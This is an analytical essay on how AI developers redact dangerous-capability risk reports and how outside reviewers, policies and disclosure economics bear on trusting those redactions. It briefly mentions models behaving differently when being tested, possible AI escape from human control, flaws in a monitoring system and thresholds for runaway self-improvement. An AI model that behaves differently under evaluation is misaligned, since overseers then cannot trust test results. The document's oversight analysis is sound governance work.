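The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which follows Meta's safety framework, describes its most sensitive biological tests only by type, as tasks that correspond directly to harmful agents or to deliberately chosen stand-ins. It also names the outcomes of concern, such as the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Readers learn the purpose of the private tests but not their content, so outsiders can't judge from the description whether the tests were good.

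Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on outside testing before release. Its headings name the firms Gray Swan, for work including tests of the model's resistance to attack, and Irregular, for an independent cyber evaluation. No heading names an outside tester for chemical or biological weapons or mentions an attestation about withheld details. Beam's weights are public, so other researchers can run their own tests, but by then the developer can no longer recall the model.

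Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a company will sometimes disclose bad news about its weapons safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons help had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could have tried to call this gap too dangerous to reveal, but by August publishing it carried less risk. The disclosure doesn't help readers judge whatever the company still withheld.

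Before releasing its report on misuse of its models, Anthropic also let Andrew Weber, a weapons expert at the Council on Strategic Risks and former US defence official, review it. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples" of weapons developers using AI. His comment is about how serious the misuse was and does not address whether Anthropic left out the right details.

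### METR and the gpt-oss tests

The most detailed public account of an outsider reviewing a company's dangerous-capability tests comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss release in August 2025. Because anyone can download and retrain these models, OpenAI retrained the larger one as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

METR (2025) reviewed the method. It and other outside reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests on an older model. They could also question the researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR made 17:

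| Kind of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better performance from the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** |

METR notes that OpenAI's model card indicates that OpenAI adopted nine recommendations, one more than METR's own table shows. METR considered six recommendations urgent and thought OpenAI had carried out five of them. For example, OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and reran all the models. This test mattered because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests.

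OpenAI listed three recommendations from its outside reviewers that it had rejected, and explained why. Reviewers suggested letting the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keeping the best, but OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little extra gain. They also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, but OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others did not. Finally, they suggested comparing refusals by open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little.

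The two accounts differ on the sixth urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". In its model card, OpenAI counted this as implemented and said it had clarified the criteria. METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI had published no clear criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry but did not share them. Without METR's published account, readers would have had only OpenAI's version.

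Thresholds are among the facts a company can usually publish safely. OpenAI explained that it makes the decision through a holistic process that also considers threats and safeguards. That is a reason not to treat one number as decisive, but it doesn't explain why the numbers must stay secret.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post under their nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, it asked METR to remove one passage that compared the draft and published versions of the paper in connection with these same criteria. METR disclosed the edit in a footnote and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers can't find out how the versions differed. METR's review improved the tests, but it was never meant to judge what OpenAI left out of its public reports.

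### Government testers

Reed and colleagues report that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with government AI institutes. The two best-known institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

The institutes can publish at least some of what they find. Reed and colleagues cite NIST's December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Publishing a government's own test results is valuable, but it is a different task from comparing a developer's full report with the public one and judging the gaps, since an institute could confirm that a model is dangerous without reading the redacted pages.

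An institute's private access does not help the public much unless the institute also makes a public statement. Reed and colleagues scored the three reports from 2025 and gave credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if a third party had vouched for it. All three reports still failed the elicitation criterion, so no third-party attestation made up for the missing details.

How much an institute can say about a developer's material depends on its agreement with the developer and on the government's secrecy rules. Those secrecy rules are especially restrictive for specialists at national nuclear laboratories. US law keeps secret much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers about weapon design, and even confirming that an answer is right could reveal secret information. A laboratory might be able to tell the public only that it had tested a model, and perhaps tell the developer which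 kinds of question to block. Its specialists would be the best-qualified people available to approve a redaction, but outsiders could check their judgment no better than they could check the Skipjack panel's in 1993.

A government tester is also not neutral on every question. Its government may buy the developer's models or want the country's AI industry to succeed, and its officials may prefer more secrecy than is needed.

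### The shortage of independent experts

All these arrangements need someone who understands weapons, and very few such people may be independent of both the AI companies and the state. Many learned the subject in government. Others work for organisations that build the companies' tests. All three reports in the 2025 comparison used versions of the virology test from SecureBio, and the consultancies Gryphon Scientific and Faculty had helped OpenAI and Anthropic develop others. A reviewer from one of these organisations might be judging redactions in the results of a test the organisation built, for a company that could hire it again.

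The law can further reduce the number of eligible reviewers. In one of STREAM's hypothetical examples, export controls on the test material would require a developer to recruit only "US persons", after an approval process of 6 to 12 months. A foreign expert would be more independent of the US government but might not be allowed to read the material.

The best reply is to split the review between people. A statistician with no knowledge of weapons can read the full report and say whether the company hid the number of runs, changed its threshold or left out a higher score. The weapons specialist then only has to judge whether particular passages are hazardous. Wanting future contracts could still bias that judgment, but the specialist would have less room to help the company. The company could also ask two specialists with different ties, such as one from a government laboratory and one from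 a university, and let each publish any disagreement.

Splitting the work doesn't entirely remove the problem, because someone still has to decide whether a hazardous passage also changes the report's conclusion, and that takes knowledge of both the weapon and the test. For example, if a redacted answer contains one serious error, a statistician may count the answer as a failure without recognizing, as a virologist would, that any competent student would correct the error.

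## Who may redact and who may check: company policies and laws

A developer that chooses its own reviewers can also choose to have none, unless a rule requires them. Such a rule must specify on what grounds the developer may redact, whether it must disclose any redactions, and whether an independent reviewer must see the full text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers all three points. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

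### The grounds for redaction

Anthropic promises to "aim to minimize redactions" and gives four reasons for making them:

- **Legal compliance:** export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with other parties.
- **Intellectual property:** trade secrets, technical details of models and training, or "other confidential business information".
- **Public safety:** information that someone could exploit to cause harm.
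- **Privacy:** personal information about individuals.

The company writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so it could redact for other reasons. Some of the listed grounds are broad. A company that promises a customer confidentiality gives itself a legal reason to redact what the customer does with its models. Under the second ground, any confidential business information counts as intellectual property, which may explain the inaccurate label that METR noted in March 2026.

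Since July, the policy has also required Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction, but not of omissions, in the public version. The company aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, but warns that the reasons will often be "very high-level". Readers can therefore count the redactions, though they may learn little about them.

### When an outside review is mandatory

Anthropic says it is working towards regular public reviews by outsiders. It is required to obtain one only when a report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted".

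A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if the company's models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

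Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, which is a stricter test than doubling one year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. The new rate must also be double the fastest sustained progress that the company has seen without significant help from AI.

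*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI on the February 2026 version of the policy, calls the standard for a highly capable model "a very high bar". The standard also concerns only a model's ability to do AI research. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was a mediocre AI researcher, and Anthropic redacted most of the weapons section of its report. The policy would not require any outsider to read that section, even though weapons findings are the ones the public is least able to check.

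The second condition has two parts. The redactions must remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall risk. They must also leave a reader of the public version unable to "meaningfully assess" whether to agree with the conclusions. In METR's 2025 review, the redacted estimate of effective compute would probably have met the first part, since it affected METR's own assessment. The second part is debatable, because readers could still examine the rest of the argument.

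Four parties can decide that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. As written, the policy seems to let any one of them decide alone. However, all four receive the full report, so they may find it hard to imagine how the argument looks without the redacted material.

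### How close the August report came

The August 2026 risk report shows how the first condition can depend on confidential evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), quotes the public version as saying that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and thought that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

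In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Zvi quotes. Based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, she said the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

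Anthropic could reasonably disagree, because METR's estimate of a doubling was uncertain and concerned well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to the aggregate capabilities of AI. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on how fast it was progressing and where it stood in relation to the policy.

In August, the public could not tell how close Anthropic was to being required to get a review, because some of the evidence was only in the private version. METR was already reviewing the section by agreement in this case, but a company that wanted to avoid a review could conclude, from evidence nobody else had seen, that its models fell just short of requiring one.

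Anthropic also writes the definition, and has revised it twice since February. Readers could have taken the original wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress in AI itself (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not indicate. That aim is sensible, but the second change also made a mandatory review less likely.

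### The Trust and the 200 employees

The Trust can ask for an outside review of all or part of a report, even if neither condition holds. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers. This is the policy's best provision for cases like the weapons example, but it works only if the trustees use it, and they did not request a review of the August report. They can also ask for a private review, which could improve the company's decisions but would not inform the public.

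Employees provide a different kind of check. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to promise the unredacted report to all staff with "regular clearance", the company's own category. Now Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. It says some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing company.

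These 200 people can compare the two versions and object if the public one leaves out too much, but they cannot order a review. The company says it expects them to be able to make this comparison and object. Staff may report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between recipients. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

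However, the policy does not specify who picks the 200. An employee who thought the weapons section was too heavily redacted might also struggle to identify a violation, since the policy sets no firm limit on how much the company may remove.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That party could confirm that the company had disclosed its redactions, but its job does not include judging whether the company's decisions were good.

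### Terms for external reviewers

In a mandatory review, Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. It may withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and it says that sensitivity alone would not be a reason to withhold material.

Every section must go to at least one reviewer, but since July the policy has explicitly allowed different reviewers to take different sections. This helps when a report covers both virology and computer security. But it may also mean that no outsider reads the whole report, so contradictions between sections could go unnoticed.

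Anthropic sets a nonbinding 30-day target for public comments. A month may be enough to judge an argument and its redactions, but not to investigate the evidence behind them. METR's study of the company's research speed, a much larger project outside this mandatory process, drew on about 11 weeks of access. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models almost four months after the date it described.

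The policy sets rules for choosing reviewers based on expertise, candour and conflicts of interest. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, for example because a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not live with, or have a family or romantic relationship with, anyone at the company.

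These limits would exclude reviewers with obvious conflicts of interest but not those with subtler ones. Reviewers should not come from teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that got half its income from them could still qualify. The policy also has no specific rule on free model use or the hope of being invited back, both of which matter to METR. The company chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them.

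Reviewers must assess the redactions against the same four criteria METR applied. They may not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Beyond that, they "will not be restricted in what they can publish", and they may criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review. METR had weaker terms in May 2026, when the company held a veto. But reviewers' most useful evidence may well be confidential, and the policy does not designate anyone to settle disputes about whether a particular fact is confidential.

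Williams and Freund objected in March that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", because it decided what to redact and rarely had to submit to independent review. Anthropic replies in the policy itself that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this sort of work. Williams and Freund thought the company could help create them by committing to use them. Anthropic has since given the Trust more power and invited evaluators in, but review is still mandatory only under narrow conditions.

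### Company policy and the law

Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust. It must publish the new text with a list of changes. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. One of those revisions added the duty to disclose redactions, which a later revision could remove.

Laws are harder for a company to change than its own policies. Safety frameworks like Anthropic's, which 11 other companies had adopted by March 2026, served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to Williams and Freund. The Safety and Security chapter of an EU code of practice explains the relevant parts of the AI Act in more detail. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

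Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that California calls for in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and the EU code calls for in safety and security reports. But Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, and its policy does not use any statute's definition of catastrophic risk. A law may therefore not allow a redaction that the policy allows.

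The law can also require secrecy. Anthropic may withhold text from its external reviewers if export controls or national security rules forbid sharing it. Dutch export controls similarly delayed one of the H5N1 papers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in November for legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. He described Anthropic's own steps in that direction as voluntary.

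### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

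The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

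Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, but METR could publicly question these without revealing the redacted text.

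Press accounts differ on the restrictions covering customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to NDTV, all three remain off limits to METR. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists them as categories that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. The difference matters because METR could tell readers whether an omitted fact about a model's architecture was material only if it had seen the fact. Otherwise, it could only report that it had no access to the subject.

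Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. As a biosecurity organisation, it is a better choice for this chapter than METR, although it also helped to build a virology test that developers use. But its terms are the most restrictive of the three. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, so a review on these terms would apparently not meet the company's own rules for mandatory reviews, which let reviewers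 publish anything that is not confidential. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

Anthropic argues that evaluators can read what it cannot publish and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity three weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready to rely on this arrangement. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on judgements whose basis is hidden.

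The October terms did not apply to METR's November study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic had broader redaction rights over the study than the October terms allow, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. The study therefore does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower powers over embedded evaluators.

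OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation before making its pledge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The terms for what they could tell the public were much tighter than those Anthropic later announced:

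| | OpenAI pilot, July–August | Anthropic's embedded METR team, October |
|---|---|---|
| What may the company remove? | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories |
| May evaluators disclose that it did? | No | Yes, and they may dispute it |
| What do they publish? | A broad summary | Their risk assessments |

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but readers of the public summary cannot tell whether the company removed anything from the summary. In August, however, OpenAI let METR and Redwood disclose redactions in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that it was negotiating terms separately for each project. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

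## How much an attestation should change a reader's mind

Readers' trust in an approved redaction should depend on how often companies redact for selfish reasons, how often reviewers approve such redactions, and whether the public hears about refusals. Nobody knows these rates for AI reports, so any worked example must use invented numbers. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India shows how much a reviewer's error rate can change when someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks the reviewer.

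### Why silence can count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that fits his words, so he does best to tell them the true number.

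In what economists call unravelling, the sellers with the best products disclose their quality first, the next best then have to follow, and in the end only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. If companies never had an innocent reason to redact a test score, the same would happen in risk reports. A company with a score of 59, just under a danger threshold of 60, would publish it because readers would otherwise assume something far worse.

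Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. He noted that the buyer must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". A marked redaction partly meets this condition because readers can see that something is missing. If a company leaves out a test run without marking the omission, readers can't tell that anything is missing, so the company faces no penalty.

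Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. Someone with an hour to read a very long risk report is in much the same position as this buyer, even if the company has redacted nothing.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of risk reports get very little such feedback, because they seldom find out what was redacted.

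### What a safety excuse changes

Unravelling also fails when silence has a believable innocent explanation. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is the classic treatment of why managers withhold news that would move their share price. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the set-up as one where the manager may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look like one with no news.

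A company can similarly use public safety as an excuse to redact a passage that is only embarrassing, because even a company whose passage really is dangerous can't prove the danger to the public without printing the passage.

Suppose 1,300 companies each test a model and write one key passage about the result. In 700 of the passages, the result is mixed with truly hazardous information, so the company has to redact the passage. The other 600 are safe to print. Half the companies in each group have a bad result.

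The 300 companies with a good result and a safe passage publish it. The 300 with a bad result and a safe passage claim a hazard and redact. Readers now see 1,000 redactions, and 30 per cent of them are self-serving. Of the 1,000, 650 cover bad results, 300 that companies are hiding and 350 in passages that really are hazardous. A reader who sees a redaction should therefore put the chance of a bad result at 65 per cent. Without the safety excuse, it would be 100 per cent. This helps the companies with something to hide and hurts the 350 that had good results and honest reasons to redact.

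A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve the redaction of the 700 hazardous passages and refuse the other 300. Readers would then know that every refused redaction hid a bad result, so those companies might as well have published. The original argument then holds again, with the reviewer's attestation replacing the proof that companies cannot give.

However, half the results behind the 700 approved redactions are still bad, the same proportion as among all 1,300 companies. The reviewer has vouched only for the reason for the redaction, so a reader who wants to know whether the model is dangerous also needs a statement about materiality.

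The argument also depends on review being easy to get. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), a paper about proving how fresh one's information is, any charge for certification prevents full disclosure, because holders of the stalest information gain too little from proving its age. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that a cost stops unravelling only if it is so large that some managers would do worse by disclosing than if they could reveal the worst possible news for free. If a review takes months, or no qualified expert is available, a company with sound redactions may reasonably skip it, and a company with bad ones can give the same reason.

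### What an approval is worth

Real reviewers make mistakes. Take the same 1,000 redactions and suppose that a strict reviewer approves 95 per cent of the justified ones and 20 per cent of the self-serving ones. After an approval, the chance that a redaction is self-serving is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 8 per cent.

The reader started at 30 per cent, so the approval was worth having. A lenient reviewer, who approves 80 per cent of the self-serving redactions, barely changes the reader's estimate:

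| Who reviews | Justified redactions approved (of 700) | Self-serving redactions approved (of 300) | Chance that an approved redaction is self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict reviewer | 665 | 60 | 8% |
| One lenient reviewer | 665 | 240 | 27% |
| Up to three strict reviewers, one approval published | 700 | 146 | 17% |
| Up to ten strict reviewers, one approval published | 700 | 268 | 28% |

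The last two rows show what happens if a company can keep asking reviewers until one approves. With strict reviewers whose mistakes are independent, a self-serving redaction still has a 49 per cent chance of getting past at least one of three (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). With ten reviewers, the published approval is even weaker evidence than a lenient reviewer's.

If readers knew about the hidden refusals, they could often tell whether a redaction was self-serving. Suppose a company asks three strict reviewers and exactly one approves the redaction. Readers who see all three answers should put the chance that the redaction was self-serving at 96 per cent. Readers who see only the approval, and don't know how many reviewers the company asked, may put it at 8 per cent.

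How often the reviewer approves justified redactions matters a great deal to someone reading a refusal, but less to someone reading an approval. If the reviewer approved 75 per cent of them instead of 95, the probability that an approved redaction is self-serving would rise only from 8 per cent to 10. When the strict reviewer refuses a redaction, the probability that it is self-serving is 87 per cent, but this would fall to 58 per cent if that reviewer also refused a quarter of the justified redactions. An objection from a reviewer who objects to everything therefore gives readers little reason to worry.

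The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who thinks 60 per cent of a company's redactions are self-serving should put the chance for a given redaction at 24 per cent after a strict reviewer approves it. A reader who starts at 10 per cent should lower their estimate to about 2 per cent. The two can still disagree about the company even if both accept everything the reviewer wrote.

None of these figures is the chance that the model is dangerous. In the example, a strict reviewer's approval lowers the chance of a bad result only from 65 to 54 per cent.

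### What a veto does to silence

Suppose a company hires one strict reviewer and can block publication of the verdict. If it blocks only refusals, a reader who sees an approval should still estimate the probability at 8 per cent. The veto changes what readers should conclude when no verdict is published.

If readers know that a review took place, a missing attestation is as informative as a refusal, and they should put the chance that the redaction is self-serving at 87 per cent. Suppose, though, that only half the companies arrange a review, and that the others have innocent reasons for not doing so. Then 500 of the 1,000 redactions are not reviewed, and 150 of those are self-serving. The reviewer refuses to attest to about 138 of the other 500, and 120 of those are self-serving. Readers see no attestation for about 638 redactions and can't tell which were refused and which were never reviewed,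 so the chance that any one of them is self-serving is 42 per cent. If only one company in ten arranges a review, the chance falls to 32 per cent, slightly above the initial 30 per cent.

Dye's argument applies here too, because readers who see no review can't tell whether one was blocked or never took place. METR's right to announce that it was reviewing an Anthropic report therefore mattered more than it may have seemed. If METR announced a review and none appeared, readers would know that one had at least begun. They wouldn't know this if the company could withdraw silently, as METR allowed in its four-company pilot.

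The calculation assumes that the veto does not affect the reviewer. If the veto makes a strict reviewer more lenient, even published approvals are weaker evidence.

### When nobody can read everything

A reviewer with thousands of pages may have to check a sample. Suppose a document has 100 redactions, 10 of them bad, and the reviewer reads 20 chosen at random. The chance of missing all the bad ones is

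(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Reading a random 20 of 100 redactions is a fairly good test for a widespread problem, but a poor one for a single important redaction. If only one of the 100 is bad, the reviewer will miss it 80 per cent of the time. Reading 50 would lower that to 50 per cent. If ten were bad, a reviewer who read 50 would almost always find at least one.

The 9.5 per cent figure also depends on the reviewer recognising every bad redaction in the sample. A reviewer who wrongly approves a fifth of them, as the strict reviewer does, would finish the sample without objecting about 16 per cent of the time. If the company picks the 20 redactions itself, none of these figures applies, because it can leave out every bad one.

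So far, AI companies' reports have had so few redactions that a reviewer could usually read them all. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report had five. Sampling is more useful for checking the evidence behind a report, such as test transcripts, or for checking the reviewers themselves.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

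Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of these under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

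- **Assignment:** the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
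- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys:

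| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed as legal (approximate) | 65% | 14% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two if auditors rarely reported a violation where there was none. It is the experiment's closest equivalent to the share of self-serving redactions that a reviewer approves. With those rates in the worked example, the chance that an approved redaction was self-serving would be 23 per cent under the old rules and about 6 per cent under the new rules.

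Auditors under the old rules also tended to report numbers just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73 per cent of their readings fell in the top quarter of the legal range, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. The new rules reduced this but did not end it.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the arrangement affected honesty more than the firm's character did. A reviewer's good record under one contract is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave under another.

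Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. If AI companies respond the same way, independent review might lead them to fix a problem before they have to report it, but only if a bad report has consequences.

#### How far the comparison goes

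The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay had an effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges and the auditors might eventually have begun to collude.

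The analogy is imperfect because no instrument measures whether a redaction was justified. If two teams measure the same chimney with the same instruments and get very different readings, one of them is probably wrong. A back-check of a redaction would show whether reviewers disagree, but not always who was right.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. AI developers have only a few qualified reviewers to draw on and mostly let them in voluntarily, so a company that dislikes its assigned reviewer could refuse to take part. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have cheated to save money, a temptation that hardly applies to a donor-funded group of researchers.

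### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Unless someone checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay and still report what the plants wanted. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients. Assigning auditors would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

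METR refuses payment, but this solves only part of the problem because the company still chooses the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers for a mandatory review, but Anthropic draws up the list, so the Trust can reject a lenient reviewer only if it can tell that the reviewer is lenient.

Under a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign reviewers from a list of qualified people. With very few experts available, the assignment could hardly be random. But even if the outside body had only three or four people to choose from, its making the choice would stop the company from asking each in turn and publishing the answer it liked. The company would need a right to object to a reviewer who worked for a competitor or couldn't keep the text secure. The outside body could publish the number of objections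 to keep the company from using that right to get a more favorable reviewer.

Reviewers also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning is costly, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. In AI, a fixed term covering several risk reports would also keep the company from dropping a reviewer after one bad verdict.

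### Votes, dissents and the right to refuse

The experiment did not test whether auditors should publish disagreements, so the case for publishing them relies on arithmetic and on experience elsewhere. Suppose three strict reviewers vote on a redaction and announce only that the majority approved it. The chance that the redaction is self-serving is about 4 per cent. That chance falls to 0.4 per cent if readers also learn that the vote was unanimous, and rises to 23 per cent if they learn that it was two to one. Readers told only the majority's verdict cannot distinguish these cases, just as they could not have known from the verdict alone that the NSABB had split 12–6 on Fouchier's paper.

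These figures exaggerate what a panel can do because they are calculated as if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The experts who endorsed withholding the botulinum sequence, for example, all relied on one laboratory's result. If all three reviewers always make the same mistake, a unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than one reviewer's approval, and the chance is back to 8 per cent. Written reasons help readers judge how far a panel's reviewers are likely to share mistakes.

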